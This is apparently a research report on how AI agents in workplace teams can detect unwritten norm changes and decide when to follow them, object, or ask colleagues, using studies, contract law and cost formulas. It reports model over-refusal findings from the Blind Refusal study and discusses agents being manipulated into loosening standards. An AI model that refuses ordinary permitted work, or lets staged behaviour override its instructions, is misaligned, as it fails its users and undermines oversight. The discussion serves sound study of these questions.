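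Other researchers have switched an agent's partner instead. *CooT* (2025) tested a network trained to coordinate from a record of recent games. In the cooking game Overcooked, the network played a few episodes with one partner and then faced another with different preferences. It needed 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to play as well as it would have without the switch. But replacing a partner is different from a group changing its conventions, and the network was not a general-purpose language model.

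NormGym could be adapted to fill the gap. At first, everyone would leave by the left door. From step 100, the background agents would switch to the right door one by one, and penalties for using it would become rarer and then stop. In a second version, agents would later start to penalise use of the left door. Comparing the two would show whether a model can detect a new permission from others' conduct alone, or only detects the change when it is penalised itself. Because the designer controls what each agent objects to, they would know when the norm changed.

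Such a test would need look-alikes as well as real changes. In some episodes, one agent would use the right door out of habit. In others, everyone would use it temporarily because something blocked the left one, or only half the group would switch. Without look-alikes, the best strategy would be to copy the most recent behaviour. An agent that did this would score 100 per cent on a test containing only real changes, but 50 per cent on a test split evenly between real changes and look-alikes. An agent that never changed its behaviour would score zero on the first test and 50 per cent on the second.

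Tests should separately score false alarms, where a model treats a rule as changed when it still holds, because language models may be prone to them. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) had groups submit numbers over many rounds. Some people kept the same number for a whole game, but none of the language models did, and model groups were much more likely to include players who changed their number every round. A model that behaved this way would quickly notice a real change in a team's practice, but it would abandon a rule that still held almost as quickly.

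The test should also record the agent's beliefs separately from its actions, since language-model agents can recognise that a partner has changed and still fail to act on it. It should run with and without a warning that norms may change, because a one-line hint made a large difference in LoSoNA. In some episodes the group should return to its old norm, to show whether the agent still remembers it. The human baseline should be typical performance rather than the best, because colleagues also take time to notice that a norm has lapsed.

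## When should an agent adopt the new practice, and when should it object?

An agent that is right that its team has changed a rule can still do harm by following the new practice if the people a mistake would hurt never agreed to the change. It can also waste everyone's time by insisting on a rule that the team dropped for good reasons. If the agent in the code-review team is now fairly sure that its colleagues accept one approval for small changes, it still has to decide whether their acceptance is enough reason to do the same.

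### The case for following the practice

Written rules are incomplete. Whoever wrote the two-approval rule was probably thinking of faulty code reaching customers, and may never have considered a misspelled button label. Colleagues settle such cases as they arise and seldom update the handbook. Trade union members exploit this gap when they "work to rule", doing exactly what the written procedures require and nothing more. This slows an organisation down because ordinary work depends on accepted shortcuts.

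Some shortcuts are better than the official method. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a mobile-phone factory in China. Workers there had found faster ways to assemble phones but went back to the official procedure whenever managers were watching. When Bernstein hung curtains around several production lines, their output rose by 10 to 15 per cent. A newcomer who kept to the official procedure on one of those lines would have slowed everyone down.

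Another argument is that a social norm depends on members' expectations, so once those change, the handbook records what the group used to require. Developers can't give an agent the current norms in advance, because no list covers every situation and the norms keep changing after training ends. The agent has to work them out when it acts. Common practice isn't always right, however. Many groups have somebody who settles disputes about the rules, such as a court or a head of department, and members adjust to those rulings. An agent working out its team's norms should therefore consider what the engineering lead would decide, as well as what the merge log shows.

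Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reach a similar view from psychology in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). In their model, people mostly act by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this one. People can state explicit norms as rules, but nobody can put implicit norms, such as how close to stand to a stranger, into exact words. "One approval is fine if the change is obviously harmless" may be partly implicit, because the team might agree on nearly every case without being able to define "obviously". An agent that followed only written rules would miss such norms.

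The same theory limits how far an agent should copy its colleagues, because what is appropriate depends on who is acting. Conduct that suits a judge, for example, may not suit a litigant. A team may allow an engineer who has maintained the payment code for five years a freedom that it wouldn't allow an AI agent that joined last month. The agent's best guide would be how the team treats other newcomers' changes. Leibo and colleagues (2024) add that shared ideas of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good.

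### The case for holding to stated rules

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) to shape the behaviour of its Claude models. The document generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every case and sometimes defeat their own purpose. But it says clear rules make the most sense when errors would be severe, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, and when flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

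All three can apply to a tacit change. A faulty merge to the payment code could overcharge thousands of customers. Current models also judge unwritten rules poorly, as the rules they invented in NormGym show. If a run of single-approval merges is enough to loosen the agent's standards, anyone who can arrange such a run can loosen them on purpose.

OpenAI also argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that published rules help people coordinate even when they disagree, and that they force any change to be made openly. A tacit convention leaves auditors without a written rule to check. OpenAI concedes, however, that explicit rules won't cover everything and that trust will increasingly depend on skills such as tracking people's intentions over time.

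The *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into levels of authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from developers, who build products on the models, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, such as a default tone. Context alone can override a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't have to add that swearing is allowed. Some other defaults, including truthfulness, give way only to an explicit instruction, because OpenAI doesn't want them to change unnoticed. A team could similarly mark each handbook rule as open or closed to informal change, which would leave the agent much less to infer.

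Under this scheme, the authority of the two-approval rule depends on its source. OpenAI gives no authority to tool outputs or quoted documents unless a higher instruction delegates it. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents as information. The merge log is therefore evidence of what the team wants, but it can't override an instruction. The same is true of the handbook if the agent only came across it while working. But if the company that deployed the agent told it to follow the handbook, the rule carries that company's authority, and a month of contrary merges doesn't remove it.

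Both companies leave room for interpretation. OpenAI tells its models to assume, when in doubt, that earlier context still applies, but to consider how much time has passed. Anthropic asks Claude to follow an unusual instruction from an operator, the business that deploys it, if the instruction plausibly has a legitimate purpose, even an unstated one. When the operator doesn't seem to have anticipated a case, Claude should consider what the operator would most plausibly want. The agent should therefore assume that the two-approval rule has a purpose, and may then conclude that a spelling correction falls outside that purpose.

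Anthropic also wants Claude to be more careful about requests to loosen its behaviour than about requests to tighten it. If a message of doubtful origin asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would follow that request from any user. By the same reasoning, one colleague's word should be enough for the agent to start seeking a second approval, but the agent may need more confirmation before it skips one.

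Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidance on whose instructions to follow fits a team of equals poorly. Anthropic ranks operators above users, but its January 2026 guidance doesn't explain how to rank one user against another. Under OpenAI's scheme, a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level, so if five colleagues all count as users, whoever wrote last would decide. Most of the guidance also concerns messages, while tacit changes happen without a message announcing them.

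### Models that defend rules without judging them

Tests suggest that language models already lean heavily towards stated rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) classify 34 reasons why a rule might not deserve compliance, for example that it is unfair, retroactive, obsolete or imposed by an illegitimate authority. They used a language model to generate 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help getting round a rule, including some with sound rules for comparison. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords and workplaces.

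Across 18 model configurations, the models declined to help in 75.4 per cent of 19,430 responses about rules that didn't deserve compliance. Many of these requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the requests that didn't. In 56.5 per cent of the refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Like the agents in Overcooked that recognised a partner's new task and carried on regardless, the models often recognised that a rule might not deserve compliance without changing what they did.

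| | Helped to evade undeserving rules | Helped to evade sound rules |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| Grok-4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |

Pattison and colleagues describe Grok-4 as more permissive rather than more discerning. The ratios support this description: Grok-4 was 1.7 times as likely to help people evade an undeserving rule as a sound one, while the average model was about six times as likely. However, Grok-4 distinguished between the two slightly better than average when measured by the difference in percentage points. An agent that simply helped more often would also help people evade rules that protect others.

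The results don't transfer directly to tacit change. The study counts sending the user to an official channel as a refusal, but "ask the lead to update the handbook" might be good advice to a colleague who wants to skip a review. The researchers also kept only cases where the injustice was obvious, which it seldom is with a half-abandoned review rule. Their main results don't report obsolete rules separately, and the models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest. The study is still good evidence that an agent may defend a rule after recognising the case against it.

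In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar blames the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, and in OpenAI's case the Model Spec in particular. The differences between companies fit that explanation but don't test it, because their models differ in many other ways. Lazar also defines normative competence differently from the researchers who study sanctions, as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. The two definitions favour different behaviour when a group is wrong. If colleagues would mock anyone who asked for a second review of the payment code, an agent that only tracked sanctions would learn to stop asking, whereas one that responded to reasons would also consider how skipping the review could affect customers.

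### When a whole group drifts

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of a group that drifted into danger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas wasn't supposed to damage them. From 1981, engineers found damage after some flights. They analysed it, concluded that the safety margin was still large enough, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Each decision became the baseline for judging the next damaged ring. In January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed on Challenger and the seven people on board died.

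Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The engineers and managers mostly followed their procedures, documented what they found and came to agree that it was normal. An observer would have seen several people acting alike, openly and without apology, over several years. The same signs help an agent recognise a real tacit change, so they can't also show that the change is safe. The astronauts had no part in the decisions that put them at risk.

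A second disaster shows what can happen when only part of an organisation changes. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Written orders required fighters to check the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered. Helicopter crews had come to fly in earlier, without trouble, but on the day of the accident the fighter pilots still expected to enter first. The helicopters were also using an identification code that the pilots didn't expect inside the zone.

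Snook calls the slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Each unit's habits made sense locally and worked for a long time. They became deadly when units that relied on different versions of the rules had to coordinate quickly. The web developers in the code-review team could cause a milder version of this problem. One approval might work well for them until the database engineers build on one of their changes, assuming two people have checked it.

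Neither book can show how often drift ends badly, because researchers study disasters after they happen and rarely study shortcuts that save ten minutes a day for twenty years. Bernstein's factory shows that such shortcuts exist. The cases differ in who stood to suffer and in whether the people who relied on the old rule knew that others had dropped it.

### Practices that most members privately reject

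A group can also drift into a practice that hardly anyone wants. In a 1993 study of drinking at Princeton University, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students were, on average, less comfortable with campus drinking habits than they thought the average student was. Each saw the others drinking and assumed they were comfortable with it. This mistake, called pluralistic ignorance, can sustain a practice for as long as people keep their doubts to themselves.

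Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change their behaviour. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that most of the young married men surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told some of the men the true level of support. Of those men, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the others.

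Suppose four of the five people on the code-review team want to bring back second reviews for database changes, but each believes the others are glad to be rid of them. The merge log would look the same if all five were content. If the agent follows the practice, it will look like one more supporter.

An AI agent may be unusually well placed to notice doubts that colleagues share but haven't voiced to each other, because they work with it one at a time. If three of them separately tell it that they feel uneasy about unreviewed database changes, the agent knows that they share this concern, even though none of them knows it. It shouldn't reveal who said what, since people may have spoken in confidence. It could suggest an anonymous poll, which was often enough to get groups to change their norm in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues.

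### How contract law handles change by conduct

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that almost every US state has adopted for sales of goods, has rules for when people don't follow the contract they signed. Under section 1-303, a pattern of conduct becomes a "course of performance" only if the contract calls for repeated performance and the other party, knowing about the conduct and having a chance to object, accepts it or doesn't object. Silence alone isn't enough. For example, an auditor who never sees the merge log hasn't accepted a new merging practice just by not objecting to it.

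Courts read the conduct and the written terms as consistent with each other where possible. If they can't, the written terms take priority, but the conduct may still show that a party has waived a term, meaning the party has given up insisting on it without abolishing it.

Section 2-209 governs how a waiver ends. Suppose a contract requires delivery every Monday, and the seller delivers on Wednesdays for six months without complaint. The buyer would probably have trouble cancelling the contract over the next Wednesday delivery. But the buyer can give reasonable notice that it will require Monday deliveries from then on, unless this would be unjust because the seller has relied on the waiver, perhaps by giving up the van it used at weekends.

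Many tacit changes are better understood as waivers of the old rule than as replacements for it. The code-review team may have stopped insisting on second reviews for small changes without deciding that it will never want them again. An agent that treats the change as a waiver would merge a spelling correction with one approval today. If a colleague asked for two approvals from now on, the agent would immediately require them for new changes, without reopening last month's merges or accusing anyone of breaking the rule.

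Some contracts try to rule out informal change. In *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), a company that had fallen behind on payments for its offices argued that the provider had agreed to a new schedule over the phone. Their contract required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides. The Court of Appeal had reasoned that parties who agree to a change orally also agree to drop such a clause. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and enforced the clause.

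Lord Sumption gave three reasons why businesses want these clauses. The clauses stop people from undermining a written agreement informally, prevent disputes about whether the parties agreed on a change and what it was, and help a company control which of its employees can agree to changes. All three reasons apply to a handbook whose rules change only when the head of engineering edits the page. The Supreme Court left some protection for people who rely on an informal change, but they must point to words or conduct, beyond the informal promise itself, that clearly showed the change was valid despite its informality.

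American law is more lenient here, since section 2-209 lets a failed attempt to change a contract operate as a waiver even when the contract requires a signed document. The disagreement is over whether to protect people who rely on the text or people who rely on each other's conduct. An agent can't settle that in general, but it can check which group is larger and which has more to lose.

A party to a contract can waive only its own rights. Five engineers can likewise waive a rule that protects them from one another's mistakes, but not one that protects their customers.

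### Five questions about a changed practice

Together, the disasters, the hidden disagreements and the contract cases suggest five things for an agent to check.

The agent should first consider who would be harmed by a mistake. The workers in Bernstein's factory could see the results of their own shortcuts, but the shuttle engineers were accepting a risk for other people. The agent should also compare the new practice with the old one, because a written rule can harm people too. Pattison and colleagues mention a housing policy that discriminates against families. Quietly ignoring such a policy may protect the people who had no say in it.

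Next, the agent should ask whether those people took part in the change. As in the test for a course of performance, it may be enough that they knew about the practice and could have objected without much trouble or fear, even if they never voted for it.

A group may agree to change a rule without having the authority to change it. All five engineers on a team might accept one approval per change, but if the company promised its auditor that two people check every change, the team can't release the company from that promise. The agent should find out who made the rule and for whose benefit.

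The agent also needs to know whether everyone affected is aware of the change. The fighter pilots Snook studied relied on a rule that others had stopped following. Even when all members know of a practice, they may be wrong about what the others think of it.

Finally, the agent should consider whether people can undo a mistake. OpenAI advises its models to prefer reversible actions and to avoid bad surprises. A team can correct a button label in a minute, but it can't recall a confidential file sent to the wrong customer.

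These questions are based on the cases above, so they can't be tested on those cases. Three practices from earlier in the report provide a fairer test.

| Practice | Who bears the cost? | Did they take part? | Can people undo the harm? | Should a newcomer follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking bribes where bribery is common | The public | No | Often not | No |
| Writing "sólo" with an accent | Hardly anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
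| Giving up footbinding | Daughters, who suffer more if it continues | No | Binding does permanent damage | Yes, even early on |

The spelling example shows that an agent shouldn't demand a good answer to every question. Spanish writers had no formal authority to change the spelling, but little depended on it. Authority and participation matter more when a mistake could do more harm. Footbinding shows why the agent needs to compare the new practice with the old one. Without that comparison, the daughters' lack of a say would have counted against ending the practice. The trial is still easy, because few readers would dispute the right answers. A harder test would compare the agent's verdicts with those of people who know a workplace well and haven't seen the questions.

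A short calculation shows how the stakes change the amount of evidence an agent needs. Let *p* be the probability that the team has accepted the new practice. If it has, waiting for an unnecessary review costs *D*. If it hasn't, merging after one approval costs *L* on average. Merging is better when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *pD*, which means that

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *D*).

Suppose an unnecessary review costs ten minutes. If a wrongly merged spelling correction costs five minutes on average, the agent should merge once *p* is above 33 per cent. If a wrongly merged change to the payment code costs eight hours, the figure is 98 per cent. An agent that is 88 per cent sure of the new practice should therefore merge the first and hold the second. (It could also ask, which has a cost of its own.)

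The formula leaves out anyone whose loss doesn't depend on what the team has accepted. A customer who pays twice for the same order loses just as much even if all five engineers had agreed to skip the second review. The agent still has to consider people outside the group, however close *p* is to 1.

### The code-review team and its status notes

The answers to these questions differ from one change to another, even within the same team. Suppose the team has also made a less important change. The handbook asks for a weekly status note under three headings, "Done", "Next" and "Blocked", but members have begun to post two plain sentences instead.

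| | Corrected error message | Change to the payment code | Shorter status notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of a mistake? | Mostly the team | Customers and the company | The team |
| Did they take part in the change? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could the team change the rule? | Probably | Not without the auditor | Yes |
| Does everyone affected know? | Probably | No | Yes |
| Can people undo a mistake? | In minutes | Only partly | At once |
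| What should the agent do? | Follow the practice openly | Keep to two approvals and object | Follow the practice |

For the error message, the agent should merge after one approval once the evidence favours the new practice. It should also note in the description of the change that one person reviewed it, which takes a few seconds and gives anyone who disagrees a chance to speak up. But if the company that deployed the agent has explicitly told it to get two approvals, it should keep doing so until someone with the right authority changes the instruction. It can point out that the instruction no longer matches what the team does.

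For the payment code, the agent should get a second approval even if it is certain that its colleagues no longer expect one. It should also object if they start merging payment changes after a single review. The objection should be specific. For example, the agent could write that four payment changes went through with one approval this month, that the auditor expects two, and that the lead needs to decide whether to restore the second review or tell the auditor. The agent should raise this with the people who can act on it instead of complaining under every merge. If the auditor agrees that automatic tests can replace the second reviewer, the agent no longer has its main reason to object.

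The lead might instead tell the agent to stop worrying and merge. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to voice its concerns but respect people's decisions about matters within their own purview. The lead can decide how the code is written but may not have the authority to set aside a promise to an outside auditor. The agent could openly decline to merge its own payment change and leave that step to a person. It shouldn't block or reverse a colleague's merge, because nobody has given it that authority. It also shouldn't pretend the change is still waiting for tests, because that would hide a disagreement the lead needs to know about.

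The agent can be much less cautious about the status notes. If several members have posted short notes for two or three weeks and nobody has asked for the headings, the agent should write short notes too. A colleague who misses the old format can say so, and the agent can switch back the same day. If it kept filling in the three headings every week, its colleagues would have more to read and might wonder whether it was correcting them.

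Even here, somebody outside the team may depend on the old rule. Suppose a program sends everything under "Blocked" to the department head, who uses it to decide which team needs help. The two-sentence notes have no such heading, so the department head has been getting an empty report and may think the team needs no help. An agent that discovers this should tell the team. In the meantime, it can keep the "Blocked" heading in its own notes and write everything else the new way.

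## When is asking the group better than guessing?

An agent that can't tell whether its team has changed a rule can ask instead of guessing. But every question takes up somebody's time, and asking about an unspoken rule can change the rule. The agent therefore has to weigh the value of an answer against these effects and choose carefully how to ask.

### The price and value of an answer

Suppose the agent in the code-review team has one approval for a change and believes with probability *p* that one is now enough for the team. If it wrongly keeps the old rule, the team loses 2 units to a needless review. If it wrongly adopts the new rule, the team loses 20 units to faults and lost trust. Asking takes 1 unit, and the answer establishes which rule applies. The numbers are illustrative, and one unit might be five minutes of a colleague's time.

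| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the old rule | 2*p* |
| Adopt the new rule | 20(1 − *p*) |
| Ask | 1 |

Asking has a lower expected loss than keeping the old rule when 2*p* is more than 1, which means *p* is above 0.5. It has a lower expected loss than adopting the new rule when 20(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* is below 0.95. The agent should therefore ask when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.95.

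The benefit of asking varies a good deal within that range. An agent that couldn't ask would switch to the new rule at a *p* of 20/22, or 0.91, where either choice has an expected loss of 1.82. Asking helps most at that point, reducing the expected loss by 0.82 after accounting for the loss from asking itself. At a *p* of 0.6, the reduction is only 0.2.

In general, if wrongly keeping the old rule costs *K*, wrongly adopting the new one costs *A* and asking costs *c*, the agent should ask when

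*c*/*K* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*A*.

No value of *p* satisfies this unless *c* is less than *KA*/(*K* + *A*).

| Case | *K* | *A* | *c* | Ask when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 20 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.95 |
| Less harmful mistake | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.75 |
| Spelling correction | 2 | 2 | 1 | Never |
| Both stakes halved | 1 | 10 | 1 | Never |
| Cheaper question | 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.975 |
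| Ten similar merges ahead | 20 | 200 | 1 | 0.05 and 0.995 |

The last row shows why one question can be worthwhile even if each merge is minor, but it exaggerates the benefit because the agent would learn something from its colleagues' merges in the meantime. An answer also goes out of date. If the team has a 2 per cent chance of changing the rule at each merge, there is an 82 per cent chance that the rule hasn't changed after ten merges.

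Answers can be wrong as well. If an answer is right with probability *r* and the agent acts on it, asking has an expected cost of

1 + (1 − *r*)[2*p* + 20(1 − *p*)].

If answers are right 90 per cent of the time, the agent should ask only when *p* is between 0.79 and 0.93. At 80 per cent, the range narrows to 0.89 to 0.91, and below about 77 per cent, asking is never the better choice. A colleague who is only fairly likely to know the rule may therefore not be worth interrupting.

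### Waiting for the right moment to ask

Mirsky and colleagues' survey of ad hoc teamwork distinguishes actions that change the world from epistemic actions, which produce knowledge. Asking a question is an epistemic action, and its value depends partly on when the agent asks.

*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Mirsky, Macke and colleagues, 2020) studies when to ask, using two simulated agents on a grid. A worker walks to one of several workstations, each needing a different tool. A fetcher has to bring the right tool from a toolbox but doesn't know where the worker is going. The fetcher can ask, and the worker always answers truthfully but loses a move by answering.

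In their small example with three stations, the fetcher needs six steps to reach the toolbox, whichever tool it will need. The worker's route may not show whether it is heading for station 1 or station 2 until step 9, so a question that distinguishes those two stations is most useful at step 6. Asking earlier may waste a question on something the worker's next turn would have revealed, and asking later may leave the fetcher waiting at the toolbox. Asking whether the worker is going to station 3 never helps, because the route reveals that by step 5 at the latest.

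The researchers then tested this on 100 random grids with 400 stations each. Each yes-or-no question the fetcher asked covered half of the stations still possible. A fetcher that knew the goal from the start took 65 steps on average. One that began asking at the toolbox and continued until it was sure needed 3.65 more steps, compared with 7.25 more for the best strategy that ignored this timing. Later research on questions that take time or effort estimates when two possible plans are expected to diverge, instead of relying on the latest point at which they could.

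The agent in the code-review team needs a first approval under either rule, so it doesn't need to know which rule applies until it has that approval. By then, a colleague's merge may have made the question unnecessary. Selective communication also reduces the number of messages. In the simulations in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, a team that communicated cautiously at every turn exchanged at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as one that weighed the overhead of each message.

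The worker in the grid experiment has a single goal, knows what it is, and doesn't change it when asked about it. A team partway through changing a rule may meet none of these conditions.

### How people check what others mean

People often interrupt each other with questions. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) counted 2,053 cases of "other-initiated repair" in about 48 hours of informal conversation across 12 languages, or about one every 1.4 minutes. In these cases, a listener signals a problem with what somebody has just said and the speaker fixes it.

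In nearly all the cases, listeners used one of three forms or a combination of them. With an open request, such as "Huh?", the listener signals only that something went wrong. A restricted request, such as "Who?", identifies the part that was unclear. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", gives an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

In every language, people tended to ask the most specific question they could. They used open requests mainly when noise, overlapping speech or another activity had interfered. A specific question takes more effort to ask than an open one but less to answer. On average, the question and the fix together were about as long as the original remark.

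An agent that has watched a month of merges knows enough to ask a specific question. A colleague can answer "Is one approval enough for this spelling fix, or do you want two?" in one word, while "What is the review policy?" requires a long explanation. Naming both options also makes a busy colleague less likely to simply say yes.

The wording of a question also affects who seems to be at fault. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, a study of repair in Vietnamese, notes that ways of asking differ in how they assign responsibility for the trouble and in what they imply about who knows what. An agent that asks "Why did this go in with one approval?" puts the author of the change on the spot, while one that asks "Have I missed a change in how we review small fixes?" suggests that it is the one who needs to catch up.

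The comparison with everyday repair has limits. The person who made an unclear remark usually knows what they meant, but nobody laid down a tacit rule, so each colleague can report only their own understanding of it. Dingemanse's recordings are also of families and friends talking face to face, where ignoring a question is awkward. In written discussions, people often start a repair that nobody completes, according to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*. If the agent has only a 60 per cent chance of getting a reply, and otherwise falls back on its best guess, the range in which asking is better than guessing shrinks to between 0.83 and 0.92.

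### Do language models ask when they should?

Models differ widely in how often they ask questions when a task leaves out information they need. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three older models on such tasks, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, by which time an agent may already have acted on a wrong assumption.

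Newer models still ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, while no other model exceeded 5 per cent. Of the models' 609 questions, only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

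It isn't clear that the questions helped. When the same task came up with and without a question, asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five. About 9 per cent of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task, and cases with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others. Instructions strongly affected how often agents asked. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked in 78 per cent of cases where the user wanted to review the work first and 16 per cent of cases where the user told them to go ahead. A team could probably get more useful questions by telling its agent which kinds of change to ask about.

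Those tests involve one user at a time. In a group, the agent also has to work out whom to ask and when to speak. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents that serve several simulated people with different goals and permissions. The right response may be to help, ask for clarification, refuse or stay out of a side conversation. The best systems met everyone's requirements in 62 per cent of cases without software tools and 65 per cent with them. Capable systems did worse in groups of four to seven than in groups of two or three. The score covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't show how many failures came from the agent not asking a question.

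Timing is a separate difficulty. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people chat in small groups, write factual messages that would have helped, and mark when they would have wanted each one. Models then followed the conversations turn by turn and chose when to post the messages. They picked a turn that some participant considered ideal 19.0 per cent of the time, and 46.4 per cent of their choices came before anyone would have welcomed the message. People who hadn't taken part in the chats also found this hard. They picked an ideal turn 23.7 per cent of the time and were too early 39.7 per cent of the time, while the best model configuration picked an ideal turn 32.8 per cent of the time.

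When models explained why they were speaking up, 93 per cent of the reasons they gave were only that the message was relevant, and they almost never considered waiting. The messages were mostly facts, so the result may not fully apply to questions. But an agent that asks about the review rule as soon as somebody mentions reviews would make the same mistake.

Agents that work mainly with other agents can't count on getting their questions answered. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent answered 74 per cent of its workers' questions in one set-up, usually within seconds. In teams whose workers ran on another model, leads answered only 9 to 20 per cent. Workers hardly ever wrote to each other, although a fellow worker may know more about current practice than the lead does. In *MECoBench* (2026), AI agents that asked each other more coordination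 questions tended to succeed less often, perhaps because they asked when they were already struggling.

### What a question does to a tacit rule

The fetcher's question doesn't change where the worker is going, but a question about a tacit rule can change the rule. If the agent asks in the team's channel whether small changes still need two approvals, everyone knows that everyone has seen the question. The engineering lead may have been happy to let people get by with fewer, but now has to approve the practice openly or forbid it.

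The agent should count this possibility when deciding whether to ask. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the lead responds by restoring two approvals for everything, which would mean a loss of 30 for the team over the next few months. The expected loss from asking then rises from 1 to 4. Since even a perfect answer is worth at most 1.82 for this one merge, the agent shouldn't ask in that way. But if second reviews would catch faults that the team has been missing, restoring them is a benefit. And the team's embarrassment is a poor reason for the agent to keep quiet when a missing review could harm customers.

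The agent may also get the official answer instead of the true one. A colleague who merges with one approval every week may still reply "two, it's in the handbook", especially if a manager can read the exchange. Suppose people who accept the new practice would quote the handbook 40 per cent of the time, and people who hold to the old rule always would. An agent that was 90 per cent sure of the new practice should still be 78 per cent sure after hearing the official answer, which is much weaker evidence about the team than it sounds. The agent should get the second review this time, because at the original stakes it needs to be more than 91 per cent sure of the new practice before merging without one. With answers like these, asking is better than guessing only when *p* is between 0.83 and 0.91.

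The agent can make it easier for people to answer frankly by asking about the case in hand. For a four-line fix, it could ask "Do you want a second reviewer on this one?" rather than "Do we still follow the two-approval rule?", which people might have to answer by admitting that they break the rule. It may also need to ask separately what people usually do and whether anyone would mind.

Evidence from real workplaces suggests that these side effects matter. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company, where an AI agent had joined the teams' chats and documents. The agent often mistook successive versions of a document for contradictions. One morning, developers found a string of comments from it about what needed updating, and dealing with these took many of them away from their work. An agent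 that queried every difference between the handbook and the merge log could cause the same irritation.

The agent's suggestions also created obligations. When it proposed a meeting between two people who were discussing something in the chat, they had to turn down a meeting neither had wanted. One participant said people take time to explain things to a junior colleague but expect an agent to bring value, so an agent's questions may use up goodwill faster than a human newcomer's.

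Some people felt watched. One described moving hiring discussions to a channel the agent couldn't see, and another suspected that the team was using its shared chat less. If colleagues respond to questions about their shortcuts in the same way, the agent will no longer see the behavior it needs to learn from. Qadri and colleagues interviewed people at a single company and didn't compare different ways of asking, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often.

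### Four ways to find out

The agent can put its question to one person, put it to everyone, or build it into what it does.

| Method | Example | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one member privately | "Is one approval enough for this fix, or do you want two?" | Get the second review |
| Ask the whole group | "Should small fixes need one approval or two?" | Keep the old rule |
| State the assumption while acting | "Spelling fix, so I'm merging with one approval. Tell me if you'd like a second." | Treat as some evidence for the new rule |
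| Try the new practice on a reversible case | The agent merges a spelling fix without comment | Treat as almost no evidence |

A private question interrupts only one person, who can answer without an audience. The reviewer who has just approved the change is often the best person to ask, since they already have it open and don't have to speak for the whole team. But one colleague may be wrong about what the others accept, or may belong to a subgroup with its own practice. Some people also dislike private messages from an agent. One of Qadri's participants didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive them, although the system was designed to require consent.

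The developers of the agent in that study protected confidences by preventing it from using in the group what people had told it privately. Some participants found that this made it less useful. An agent that learns the review rule in a private chat should therefore ask whether it may use the rule in the group without naming who told it.

Asking the whole group takes more attention, but it gives everyone the same answer and can reveal that members disagree. It makes most sense when the agent expects many similar cases, when subgroups have to work together, or when the rule affects people outside the team and somebody ought to decide it openly. Microsoft's *Building Agents for Teams* (2026) recommends replying in threads, so that people who aren't involved can scroll past. It also suggests emoji reactions as a quiet way to acknowledge a message. Emoji are less suitable for settling a rule,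 because they may already have a meaning in the group. One of Qadri's participants found that an agent's emoji confused colleagues who used emoji to show that somebody was dealing with a problem. The agent should also keep its question short. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 teammates in 37 student teams wrote messages nearly three times as long as people's, despite instructions to be brief.

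Stating an assumption in a note works like a restricted offer, except that work continues unless somebody objects. It suits changes the team can easily undo, as long as someone will read the note in time. For a change that is harder to undo, the agent can announce its plan and wait a few hours first. If it does this for every merge, though, colleagues will stop reading the notes, and their silence will be weaker evidence that they agree.

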